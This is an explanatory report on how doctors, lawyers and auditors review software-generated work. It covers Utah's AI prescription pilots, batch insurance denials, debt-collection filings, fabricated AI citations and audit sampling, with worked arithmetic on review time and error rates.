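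The newer agreements set more exact targets for the software. Doctronic's original agreement listed measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but no pass marks. Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric prescriptions, has to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short of that. In the acne pilot, two independent doctors have to approve every prescription at first. Once agreement reaches 95% over hundreds of cases and the software has never failed to stop when a rule required it, the company can apply to have doctors review prescriptions weekly, after they are released. Later, doctors check at least 10% of each month's cases.

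Even with a strict pass mark, the true error rate could be higher than the mark suggests. Legion could pass with up to four disagreements in 250 requests, and if all four were real errors, the true rate could be as high as 3.7%. A pass mark for agreement also pressures the reviewing doctors to agree, because every objection delays the company's progress. The state could counter this by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and requiring the doctors to find them.

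Every prescription in these pilots goes out under a doctor's licence, including those that no doctor has read. The state says a doctor approves each renewal "either directly or through the protocol" that doctors set for the software. In the sampling example above, one doctor would be responsible for 59 automatic renewals a day and read six of them. The phases set the share of renewals that doctors must check, but they don't limit how many one doctor can be responsible for.

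Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026. To continue, Doctronic needs a new decision from the office, which can grant up to two 12-month extensions.

### Insurers that denied claims in batches

The worry in Utah is that doctors will approve too much, but the complaint against American health insurers has been that their doctors signed refusals prepared by software. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at the insurer Cigna. The system checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system put the claim in a batch for a company doctor to deny. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average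 of 1.2 seconds on each.

Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each. No doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the signatures added almost nothing to the software's decision.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was a simple sorting tool, not AI, used to speed up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also argued that the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. But a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill, and may avoid the next test as a result.

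In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argued that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would judge whether care was necessary, and that signing a batch of denials did not count as doing so. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue.

States have responded with laws that require a person to make the decision. Under a California law that took effect in January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny or delay care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. An Arizona law that took effect in the summer of 2026 adds that a medical director must review each such denial individually and use independent judgement. A licensing requirement alone doesn't prevent a doctor from clicking through 50 denials in ten seconds. Neither law sets a minimum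 time per case or a daily maximum, as the federal rule for cervical smears does. To enforce the requirement for independent judgement, a regulator could start by checking the time stamps, which reporters used to calculate the 1.2-second figure.

These laws direct doctors' time to the decisions where a mistake is most likely to hurt the patient. An insurer's software can approve a claim on its own with little risk to the patient, but a wrong denial can deprive them of treatment or money. With prescriptions, the dangerous mistake is usually a wrong approval, and Utah's doctors stop reading the software's approvals in phase three. Wrongly withholding a drug can also do harm, but Utah's software sends doubtful requests to a doctor instead of refusing them.

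### The AMA and the case for autonomous care

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, opposes taking them out of such decisions. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework the AMA published in August with the Digital Medicine Society, accepts that AI will change how doctors work and that "the practice of medicine must evolve". It argues that doctors have always adopted new tools while keeping the same core responsibilities. The framework identifies five of these, including human connection, clinical judgement and the responsible use of technology (Owens, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). In June the AMA had also adopted policies that call for physician oversight wherever AI affects care or insurance coverage (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026).

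In the same week as the framework, the medical journal JAMA published an opinion article, co-written by the former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, that argued the reverse. The article argues that generative AI already matches or outperforms doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. It predicts that AI better than doctors will be ready to do some medical work unsupervised by 2030, and warns that keeping a human in the loop may make results worse. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room.

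The argument for autonomy is strongest for routine decisions about stable patients, so chest pain is a poor test of it. The evidence is mixed on whether a doctor's review makes such routine decisions better or worse. In the studies described earlier, doctors with access to GPT-4 diagnosed less accurately than the model did alone, but second readers improved on the accuracy of a mammography AI. Reviewers seem to help when they have knowledge that the software lacks, and a doctor who approves a renewal from the software's own summary often has none. This weakens the AMA's case for having a doctor approve every renewal, but supports the Utah board's point that somebody should see the patient from time to time.

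The AMA also doesn't specify how much reviewing these responsibilities require, so each clinic has to work that out. A doctor who signs 300 renewals a day and one who signs 30 can both claim to exercise clinical judgement. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) covers a second AMA framework, which followed in October, on who should bear responsibility when clinical AI fails. Liability could limit such workloads more effectively than a statement of principles if it falls on whoever decides how many cases the doctor has to sign.

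Utah could provide better evidence on autonomous renewals than either side has now, but its pilot has no comparison group. The state's own memorandum suggests that busy clinics approve many renewals with little thought, so software that got one renewal in 100 wrong might be better or worse than normal care. To find out, the state could randomly assign requests to the software or to an ordinary clinic, have doctors judge both sets of decisions without knowing which were the software's, and follow what happened to the patients.

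## Lawyers who sign work they did not produce

The patients who sued Cigna argued that a doctor who signs a batch of denials has not reviewed them. American courts had already considered a similar argument about lawyers, in cases against debt-collection firms that sued hundreds of people a day using software-generated papers. These cases are the closest thing the legal profession has to a minimum standard of human review.

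### Four seconds for a lawsuit

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bans false or misleading statements in debt collection. Courts have reasoned that a lawyer's signature on a collection letter or lawsuit implies that a lawyer has reviewed the case and formed a professional judgement. If no lawyer has, the signature misleads the debtor, even if the debt is real. Lawyers call the required review *meaningful attorney involvement*.

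The best-known ruling on lawsuits is Judge McNulty's in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014). Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, received account data from companies that buy unpaid debts. Its computers and non-lawyer staff screened out people who had died or gone bankrupt, and software filled in a one-page complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. A lawyer named Ralph Gulko then compared the complaint on one screen with a summary of the data on another, and typed "GD", for "good", to sign it. He usually reviewed 300 to 400 complaints a day, and sometimes as many as 1,000. He had the complaint against Daniel Bock open for four seconds, and on the day he signed it he reviewed 673 complaints and rejected ten.

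At four seconds each, 673 complaints take 45 minutes. At five minutes each, as in the running example, they would take 56 hours.

McNulty found nothing wrong with the automation itself. But he held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer who signs it has drafted or carefully reviewed it, and has inquired reasonably enough to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support it. Gulko had done neither. Nobody at Pressler had read Bock's credit card agreement or the document that transferred his debt to the company suing him, and the firm's software had not checked them either. Gulko's two screens showed only what the client had sent, so studying them for longer would not have told him whether the company owned the debt.

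McNulty also relied on an earlier New York ruling that the lawyer who signs must do the review, and that nobody else's review can replace it, even that of another lawyer on the same case. But he suggested that the four seconds might matter less if the lawyer had learned the documents' contents some other way. A lawyer who has studied a bank's standard card agreement once could presumably use that knowledge on thousands of accounts. McNulty's ruling therefore sets a minimum for what the lawyer must know about each case, but not for how long the lawyer must spend on it.

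An appeals court set the ruling aside on 27 July 2016 (Burr & Forman, *Third Circuit Remands Meaningful Attorney Review FDCPA Decision*, 2016). The law firm Ballard Spahr says the appeals court wanted McNulty's court to consider whether Bock had *standing*, meaning an injury concrete enough to let him sue. The appeals court did not reject the standard for lawyers' review. The lower court then found that the lack of meaningful involvement by a lawyer was itself such an injury and ruled for Bock again (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Court Finds Lack of Attorney Meaningful Involvement Sufficient for Article III Standing*, 2017). As a trial court's decision, this second ruling does not bind other courts.

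### The Hanna settlement

In 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued the Georgia firm Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, alleging that automated processes and non-lawyer staff had produced the firm's lawsuits. According to JD Supra's *CFPB Settles with Debt Collection Mill*, the complaint alleged that the firm filed more than 350,000 lawsuits between 2009 and 2013 with eight to 16 lawyers, who rarely spent more than a minute on each suit.

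Over five years of 250 working days, that is 280 lawsuits a day, or between 18 and 35 per lawyer. A lawyer who spent six hours a day only on these lawsuits could have given each one at least ten minutes. But the CFPB also alleged that one of the lawyers had signed more than 130,000 lawsuits in two years, about 260 per working day, which leaves less than a minute and a half for each. A firm's average ratio can therefore look manageable even when one lawyer signs far more lawsuits than anyone could read.

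The *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016) of the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, which settled the case, lists what the responsible lawyer must do before each lawsuit. The lawyer must log in to the debtor's file, so that the software records the visit, and read original documents that show the debtor's name, part of the account number and the amount claimed. The lawyer must also confirm that the time limit for suing has not passed, that no bankruptcy prevents the lawsuit, and that the debtor's identity and address are correct. The lawyer may confirm these points by any method that has proved reliable in the past, which can include software. The lawyer must then certify in writing that the lawsuit complies with the order.

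The order sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases. It does make rushing easier to detect, because a regulator can compare the log-in records with the number of lawsuits. The firm paid a penalty of $3.1 million without admitting or denying the allegations. Smith Debnam's *Law Firm Assessed $3.1 Million Fine* notes that the order binds only that firm.

Later in 2016 the CFPB took similar action against Pressler. According to Carlton Fields' *CFPB Sanctions Law Firm and Debt Buyer*, only 19 of Pressler's more than 300 employees were lawyers, and they typically spent less than a few minutes on each set of papers. But the CFPB lost in 2018, when a federal court in Ohio found that lawyers at Weltman, Weinberg & Reis had been meaningfully involved in the firm's collection letters. The CFPB then proposed a rule that included steps lawyers could take to protect themselves from such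 claims, but it left those steps out of the final version in 2020. American lawyers therefore still don't know how much review time is enough, although they know that four seconds is too little.

### What American ethics rules require

Outside debt collection, a lawyer's duty to supervise comes mainly from the professional conduct rules that each state adopts, usually based on models from the American Bar Association (ABA). Under Model Rule 5.1, lawyers who manage a firm or supervise other lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure those lawyers follow the rules. Rule 5.3 extends this duty to supervising non-lawyers who help with legal work. Supervisors are responsible for a breach if they ordered or approved it, or if they learned of it in time to prevent harm and did nothing.

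Rule 5.3 was written with paralegals and outside contractors in mind. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, interprets the two rules in *Ethical requirements* as requiring lawyers to supervise any non-lawyer assistance, whether from a person or from AI. The ABA's first formal opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, takes a similar approach. It tells managers to set clear policies on how their firms use AI, and supervisors to make sure that lawyers and staff are trained to follow them.

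Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to check less when using a tool that was built for legal work and has proved reliable in that lawyer's experience, or when only asking for ideas. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate.

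The opinion doesn't specify how large the smaller set should be. If a lawyer checks 50 summaries and finds no errors, then by the rule of three the error rate is probably below 6%, so up to 60 of the next 1,000 summaries could still be wrong. To lower that limit to ten, the lawyer would have to check 300 summaries and find no errors. At 20 minutes each, that would take 100 hours instead of 17.

The opinion is stricter about court filings. Before submitting AI-assisted work to a court, the lawyer must review the citations and analysis and correct any errors, including misleading arguments and a failure to mention binding precedent.

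Neither the rules nor the opinion limits how many people or systems one lawyer may supervise, or how many documents a lawyer may sign in a day. The opinion is advisory, since each state enforces its own rules. A lawyer usually finds out whether their efforts were "reasonable" after something has gone wrong.

### Supervised staff in England after Mazur

Under English law, only an authorised person, such as a solicitor, may "carry on the conduct of litigation", which includes formal steps such as starting a lawsuit. Anyone else who does so commits a crime and can go to prison for up to two years. Yet solicitors have long left routine steps to clerks and paralegals.

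*Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* began as a dispute over more than £50,000 in unpaid legal fees. The firm hired to recover the money let its head of commercial litigation sign the claim, although he had no practising certificate (Glassey, 2026, *Court Of Appeal Confirms Unauthorised Individuals Can Lawfully Perform Tasks*). In 2025 the High Court ruled that someone in his position could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under supervision.

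The Law Society, which represents solicitors, argued on appeal that a solicitor had to approve the documents before staff started any lawsuit, even when a deadline was about to pass and nobody could reach the solicitor. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) proposed an exception for simple matters such as debt claims, if the firm had rigorous controls, and the Law Society adopted this exception.

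The Court of Appeal went further on 31 March 2026 in *CILEX and others v Mazur and others*. In the leading judgment, Birss (2026) held that staff may perform any of these tasks on a solicitor's behalf, as long as the solicitor keeps responsibility and properly supervises them. Some work will need approval in advance. For routine work, regular meetings and checks on a sample may be enough. Lady Justice Andrews added that staff still commit an offence if in reality they are running the case themselves.

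The court left the details of supervision to the regulators. The SRA published new guidance in June 2026, SRA's *Effective supervision*, which asks firms to consider how many people each supervisor can oversee but gives no number. Its fictional case studies come closer to one:

| Team | Supervision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One solicitor, three legal executives and five paralegals, on minor injury claims | The solicitor writes the templates, meets the executives weekly and has the work audited | Presented as a workable model |
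| One solicitor and ten paralegals, on high-volume work | The solicitor, who also has a caseload, looks at their work every few months | Not effective |
| Junior staff on a large volume of high-risk cases | Supervisors check a small sample | Not effective |
| Twelve paralegals, on consumer claims | A lawyer with other duties works three days a week and mostly waits for questions | £30,000 fine; the firm hires three more lawyers |
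| Six paralegals, advising on leases | A partner helps when asked but checks no other advice | £15,000 fine |

The solicitor whose supervision is acceptable is responsible for eight people and the one whose supervision is unacceptable is responsible for ten, but the two extra people hardly explain the difference. The first solicitor has weekly contact with the team and personally decides whether each medical report supports the claim, while the second barely sees the work. For broadly low-risk, standardised work, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) lets supervisors check a small sample, provided it includes work that staff did not ask them to look at.

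In the lease example, a housing developer changes its standard terms, but the paralegals keep using the old template for more than five years. The mistake would have been obvious if the partner had compared a single new lease with the advice about it. Sampling finds this kind of error quickly because the error affects every output of one type, but it is much worse at finding an error that affects one lease in 500.

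Under the English approach, a solicitor could use Gulko's 45 minutes to read nine debt claims properly, at five minutes each, and let the rest go out under a well-designed process. If one claim in ten had a fault and the solicitor recognised 80% of the faults, reading nine claims chosen at random each day would give the solicitor a 53% chance of finding at least one fault on the first day and a 98% chance within a week. Spending four seconds on every claim would probably never reveal a missing transfer document. But people could still face faulty lawsuits from claims outside the sample, and under McNulty's test an American lawyer who signed one of those claims would not have made the necessary inquiry.

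*Mazur* concerned people, and it is uncertain how far solicitors can rely on it when they delegate to software. A paralegal can notice that a client sounds confused, ask for help, or explain a decision. The SRA's guidance has only a short passage on AI and no case studies involving it. In that passage, the SRA calls for suitable human review and says that an authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility. The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* advises firms to keep records showing that authorised people take responsibility for the key formal steps and strategic decisions, which would be sensible for AI-assisted cases too.

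### Garfield, a law firm built around AI

The SRA had already authorised Garfield.Law in 2025. The firm does most of its work with an AI system, helping businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The SRA called it the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised to provide regulated legal services.

Before approving Garfield, the SRA checked how the firm would control the quality of its work, protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and manage hallucinations. According to the Law Gazette, the system is not allowed to propose case law and takes no step without the client's approval, and named solicitors remain accountable for standards.

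The ban on proposing case law prevents one kind of error, so solicitors don't have to catch it. The client's approval gives less protection. A builder can confirm that a customer has not paid an invoice, but probably can't tell whether the claim relies on the wrong term of the contract. Garfield's solicitors have to catch such mistakes.

Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that Philip Young, a co-founder of Garfield, was reading every document the system generated during the launch and planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results. Like the Utah prescription pilot, Garfield starts with full review and plans to relax it later, but the published conditions don't set a number of cases or an error rate that it must reach first. If reading the papers for a claim takes ten minutes, one solicitor can read 36 claims in a six-hour day. By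 reading only one in ten, the same solicitor could take responsibility for 360 claims a day, of which 324 would go out unread.

### Fabricated citations

Lawyers who use AI sometimes file documents that cite cases that do not exist. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute or two, and an invented one will almost always fail to appear, so a fabricated citation usually means that nobody looked it up. These filings are therefore evidence of skipped checks, but provide little evidence of how well lawyers perform the checks they do make. Someone who reads a contract carefully, for example, may still miss a bad clause.

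The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains the worldwide database mentioned earlier, which lists 2,149 such cases. Many involve people who represented themselves, so the total includes more than lawyers' failures.

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California insurance dispute, lawyers at two firms each left the checking of a brief's citations to somebody else, and nobody did it. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, who turned it into the brief without knowing that AI had been involved. About nine of the 27 citations had errors, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling part of the dispute, asked about two citations he could not find. The lawyers removed those and filed a new version that still contained at least six errors from the AI. Wilner wrote that the brief had nearly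 persuaded him, and he ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

Looking up all 27 citations, at two minutes each, would have taken less than an hour. If two lawyers check independently and each catches 80% of errors, 4% get through, but every error gets through if each lawyer assumes that the other has checked. This is a practical reason for the rule McNulty borrowed, that the lawyer who signs cannot rely on another lawyer's review.

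Courts have punished lawyers who relied on work by colleagues or clients, as well as those who used AI themselves. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after one did the research with ChatGPT and the other signed the result. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama judge removed three lawyers from a case, including a senior one who had not checked the citations a colleague added. The judge said that fines and embarrassment had evidently not been enough to stop the problem. In the English case of *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), a solicitor relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

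None of these rulings depended on how many documents the lawyer was supervising, and a heavy workload did not excuse a missing check. The sanctions show that signing a document carries personal risk, but not whether that risk has made lawyers check more. The database has kept growing since *Mata*, but AI use has grown too, and judges and opponents now know to look for invented cases.

### Why caught filings give no error rate

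To work out how often AI-assisted filings contain fabricated citations, one would need to know how many such filings there are and what share of the bad ones somebody notices. Neither figure is available. The number of recorded cases is roughly

AI-assisted filings × share with a fabricated citation × share of those that somebody notices and records

Two invented situations would produce about the same database:

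| | Careless lawyers, few caught | Careful lawyers, many caught |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 500,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share with a fabricated citation | 2% | 0.04% |
| Filings with a fabricated citation | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Share noticed and recorded | 20% | 50% |
| Recorded cases | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The error rate in the first column is 50 times that in the second. A court could estimate the error rate by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings. This would be much easier than auditing contracts or legal advice, because citations are public and quick to check.

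### A citation, a clause and a missing argument

A lawyer who supervises drafting systems can choose among checks that take very different amounts of time. Suppose a system writes a court brief with 20 citations. It takes one minute to confirm that a case exists, and another eight to read enough of it to judge whether it supports the point. It takes three hours to find out whether the brief leaves out an important argument, because the lawyer has to study the file and work out what the client should be arguing. These times are invented, but the differences are realistic.

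| What the lawyer checks | Minutes per brief | Briefs per lawyer in a six-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Every cited case exists | 20 | 18 |
| Every cited case exists and supports its point | 180 | 2 |
| Both of these, and no important argument is missing | 360 | 1 |

If each system writes two briefs a day, a lawyer could supervise nine systems, one system or only half the output of one, depending on how thoroughly they check each brief. In all three cases, the lawyer could tell a client that they had checked every brief.

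Software can do much of the work in the first row, which would save the lawyer 20 minutes. But a lawyer who does everything in the third row would still need 340 minutes per brief, so automating the easiest check barely increases the number of systems a thorough reviewer can cover.

Checking a contract clause often takes longer than reading it. A lawyer might read a limit on liability in two minutes and find nothing wrong with it, but the clause may use five defined terms, and three other clauses may create exceptions. At two minutes for each of those, the check takes 18 minutes. The lawyer also has to know what the client agreed to, which may be recorded only in an email. If the contract is based on the firm's standard form, software can shorten the check by highlighting the differences, provided the form is up to date.

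A missing argument is harder to find because nothing in the draft points to it. A tenant's lawyer might receive a well-written brief about unpaid rent that never mentions that the landlord served notice on the wrong date. Every citation could be real and every sentence true, and the lawyer would discover the problem only by reading the notice. Opinion 512 requires American lawyers to correct a similar omission, the failure to mention a binding precedent, but it can't specify how long they should search.

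Links to sources help lawyers check the clauses a tool finds, but not the ones it misses. Thomson Reuters describes a tool that searches a set of contracts for clauses on a subject, such as a change in a company's ownership, and links each finding to its source passage. A lawyer can then confirm each finding quickly. To estimate how many clauses the tool missed, somebody has to read a sample of the contracts in which it found nothing, as lawyers do with discarded documents in litigation.

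Sanctions may also push firms towards the quickest check, which is looking up citations. An opponent or judge can easily discover an invented case, and the lawyer who signed may lose money or a career, but a client may never learn that a brief omitted a winning argument. A firm that wanted only to avoid sanctions could have each lawyer check every citation in 18 briefs a day, sign them all, and still lose cases it should have won.

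## Accountants and auditors who review automated work

Auditors have more detailed rules than lawyers on how to review work prepared by others. An auditor examines a company's accounts and reports whether they contain a *material misstatement*, meaning an error or fraud large enough to mislead an investor. Junior staff do most of the work, managers review it, and the partner examines the hardest judgements before signing the report.

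### Why audit teams form a pyramid

Accounting firms can put many juniors under one partner because preparing a piece of audit work usually takes much longer than reviewing it. For example, a staff member might need 90 minutes to test some transactions and write up the result, a manager 20 minutes to review the write-up, and a partner five minutes. In a six-hour day, a staff member could then finish four write-ups, a manager could review 18 and a partner 72, so one partner could work with four managers and 18 staff.

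If software prepares each write-up in two minutes, the firm no longer needs the 18 staff, but reviewing 72 write-ups still takes four managers and a partner the whole day. One system running for those six hours would produce 180 write-ups, enough to keep ten managers busy. The audit becomes cheaper, but the partner can't sign for more work unless the reviewers go faster or skip some of it. Managers who no longer see the work done by hand may also lose the ability to judge it, as staff did at the accounting firm that automated its fixed-asset work.

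### Partner hours, workload and audit quality

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American listed companies. Its *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) reviews research on whether audits are better when senior people are more involved or less busy:

| Data | What researchers measured | Link with audit quality |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Partner's involvement in the audit | Positive |
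| China | Number of partners relative to staff | Positive |
| Individual audit offices | Number of managers relative to employees | Positive |
| Japan | Number of qualified accountants on the audit | Positive, with no link for unqualified staff |
| United States | Partner's time on other audits in the same period | None |
| Several countries | Very heavy workloads, such as weeks of more than 60 hours | Negative |

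Most of this evidence favours more senior involvement, but it comes from comparing audits as firms chose to staff them. A difficult audit may get more partner time and still turn out worse, which would hide the benefit of that time. The comparison would exaggerate the benefit if careful companies pay for more partner time and also keep better accounts. Researchers also can't observe audit quality directly, so they use signs such as whether the company later had to correct its accounts.

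Goodwin and Wu, whom the PCAOB cites, found no relationship between a partner's busyness and audit quality when the market is in equilibrium. Busy partners may do as well as others because firms already give more clients to the partners who can handle them, so the finding doesn't show that any partner could take on more.

The PCAOB reports the direction of these relationships but not their size, so a firm can't use its review to work out how many staff one partner should supervise. The PCAOB also cites a survey of 776 current and former auditors, which Persellin and colleagues reported in 2019. On average, the auditors worked five hours a week beyond the point at which they thought quality began to suffer, and often 20 hours beyond it at the busiest time of year. These figures rest on the auditors' own opinions, which nobody checked against errors in the audits.

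American audit firms don't have to publish the share of each audit's hours worked by partners and managers. The PCAOB's 2024 rules would have required firms that audit larger listed companies to report that share for each audit, along with the average weekly hours of the partners and managers involved.

The share of senior hours would have become harder to interpret as firms automated. In an audit of 10,000 hours, partners and managers might work 2,000, or 20%. If software then saves 5,000 hours of staff time, their share rises to 40% even though nobody spends more time on review. One commenter warned the PCAOB that AI could change how firms staff audits, and the board replied that partners, managers and staff would probably remain for the foreseeable future.

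The rules never took effect. They needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the PCAOB withdrew them on 11 February 2025, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025) reports that the board wanted the SEC under the Trump administration to support any final version, and kept the project on its agenda. The American Institute of CPAs, which represents accountants, had opposed the rules and called the decision to withdraw them "the right one", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules requiring extensive firm and engagement metrics*.

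### What a reviewer must do under American standards

The PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the American standard on supervising an audit, sets no maximum number of staff per partner. It requires reviewers to establish that the team member did the work and documented it, that the work achieved its purpose, and that the results support the conclusions. The partner can delegate much of this review to managers but keeps primary responsibility. The partner must also personally read enough to determine that the significant judgements were appropriate and that the evidence supports the audit report. All of this review must be finished before the firm releases the report.

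How closely a reviewer must supervise a team member depends on the company's size and complexity, the task, the risk of a material misstatement, and the team member's knowledge, skill and ability. A manager might spend a few minutes on an experienced colleague's test of the cash balance, but review a first-year auditor's work on a disputed estimate line by line.

The PCAOB wrote AS 1201 for teams of people, and its requirement to consider each member's ability is hard to apply to software. A manager who has worked with a junior for a year knows roughly what that person can do. An AI system may read standard invoices almost perfectly but fail on a credit note with handwritten changes, and an update may change both results. To supervise the system in proportion to its ability, a firm would need a recent error rate for each kind of document.

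AS 1201 also makes every team member responsible for raising disagreements or concerns about significant accounting issues. A junior who finds a customer's explanation odd can tell the manager, even if the test has no place to record it, but an AI system may report it only if it was designed or instructed to look for such things.

### Testing every transaction

Auditors have traditionally tested only part of a company's transactions. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, they individually examine items they consider too important to sample, such as very large ones, and may draw a sample from the rest. They then project the errors in the sample onto all the items it was drawn from. In the standard's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is one twentieth of the items, so the projected overstatement is $60,000.

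The auditor compares this figure with the *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error the account could contain without making the company's financial statements materially wrong. If that limit were $50,000, the auditor could not accept the account without further work. Auditors measure errors by their dollar amount, so one sale misstated by $2 million can matter more than a thousand sales each misstated by $5.

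AS 2315 distinguishes two reasons a test can mislead. *Sampling risk* is the risk that the sample doesn't resemble the whole. *Nonsampling risk* covers everything else, such as choosing an unsuitable test or failing to notice an error in a document. Software that tests every transaction removes sampling risk for that test but not nonsampling risk. For example, if a company never recorded some of its sales, checking every recorded sale won't reveal them. The auditor would have to start from another source, such as the shipping records.

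Testing every transaction also creates a new task, because somebody has to investigate each *exception*, a transaction that doesn't fit the rule the auditor set. In an invented example, a company makes 200,000 sales in a year. Software compares every invoice with the shipping record and the payment, and 0.5% of the sales, or 1,000, don't match. An auditor who spends 15 minutes on each exception would need 250 hours, or about 42 six-hour days. Checking a sample of 60 sales at the same speed would take 15 hours.

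The extra work finds errors that a sample would almost certainly miss. Suppose that 50 of the 200,000 sales are wrong and that 40 of these are among the exceptions. If the auditor catches 80% of those 40, they find 32 and mistakenly clear eight. The software passed the other ten, so 18 errors are missed in total. A random sample of 60 sales would have only a 1.5% chance of including any of the 50 errors. But auditors use small samples to rule out widespread errors, not to find isolated ones, which may add up to too little to mislead anyone.

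In this example, the auditor spends 240 of the 250 hours on the 960 exceptions that turn out to be harmless. Only 4% of the exceptions are real errors, so the auditor faces the same difficulty as a radiologist who rarely sees a cancer.

The exception rate then determines how many clients one auditor can cover. The next table assumes a busy season of 30 working days, with six hours a day for investigating exceptions:

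| Exception rate | Exceptions per client | Hours to investigate them | Clients per auditor in the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 50 | 3.6 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 250 | 0.7 |
| 2% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.2 |

A team that is short of time can shorten the list by loosening the rule, for instance by ignoring differences of less than $100. That may be reasonable, but the team can find out which errors it now misses only by checking a sample of the sales it dropped from the list.

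The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) cover this kind of testing, which the board calls technology-assisted analysis. They note that testing all items may return "dozens or even hundreds" of exceptions. PCAOB inspectors had already found auditors who did not properly evaluate some of the items their software identified. The amendments require the auditor to determine whether the exceptions, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls.

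Several commenters asked whether auditors could investigate just a sample of the exceptions. The PCAOB left the extent of the work to the auditor's judgement, but accepted that auditors can sometimes deal with similar exceptions as a group. In its example, customers' payments differ from their invoices because exchange rates moved. The auditor finds that the contracts allow these differences and that the company recorded them correctly. If exchange rates explained 700 of the 1,000 exceptions above, and the auditor could confirm this in ten hours, the total would fall from 250 hours to 85. The saving depends on all 700 having that cause, and a fraudulent sale in a foreign currency could easily end up in the same group.

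A test that matches invoices to shipping records may not be enough, even if it finds no exceptions. Both documents come from the company, so a dishonest manager could forge a matching pair. The PCAOB suggests that the auditor may also need to examine a sample of documents the company received from outside, such as customers' purchase orders.

Companies often give such outside information to the auditor electronically, and could alter it first. The amendments therefore require auditors to find out how the company receives and processes the information, and to test those procedures or the controls over them. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, wrote in July 2025 that its members still had questions about this requirement and that some doubted whether they could comply (CAQ, 2025). The PCAOB has since issued a policy statement on how to implement it.

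The amendments apply to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so the first audits under them will cover 2026 for many companies. They don't specifically address artificial intelligence, which the board left to its continuing research.

### Who reviews AI output at accounting firms

Large firms have introduced AI agents quickly, especially in tax. In March 2025, EY announced a platform that would give 80,000 of its tax staff 150 agents for work such as collecting data and reviewing documents. Because the 150 are kinds of agent, and many people can run the same one at once, the ratio of more than 500 people per agent doesn't measure how much output each person has to check.

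When accounting firms publicly describe how they review automated work, they are clearer about who is responsible than about how much they check. KPMG stated in Accounting Today's *AI in accounting* (July 2024) that each professional answers for what their AI assistants produce, and that a person must review any output the firm uses in its business. At RSM, another large firm, the person who used the AI reviews the result first, then a senior colleague, and then a manager, director or partner. Tax specialists also review any paper on a tax position that RSM's software drafts.

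Two companies in the same article used AI confidence scores to decide how closely to review the software's output. Armanino, an accounting firm, used a tool that categorized tens of thousands of transactions and gave each a confidence score, and its staff checked those with low scores most closely. Botkeeper, which sold bookkeeping software, at first had people review every recommendation its AI made. Later they reviewed only transactions with scores below 99%, and from April 2024 they stopped reviewing individual decisions altogether. Even if the scores were accurate, up to 1% of the transactions scored 99% or higher could have been wrong.

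Botkeeper's founder, Enrico Palmerino, argued that human review had been less dependable than it sounded. A correction could take a user five to 15 minutes, so users often let the mistake stand. That is a reason to doubt the old checks, but it doesn't show that the software no longer needed any. Botkeeper could have tested whether it did by having an accountant redo a random sample of the software's entries.

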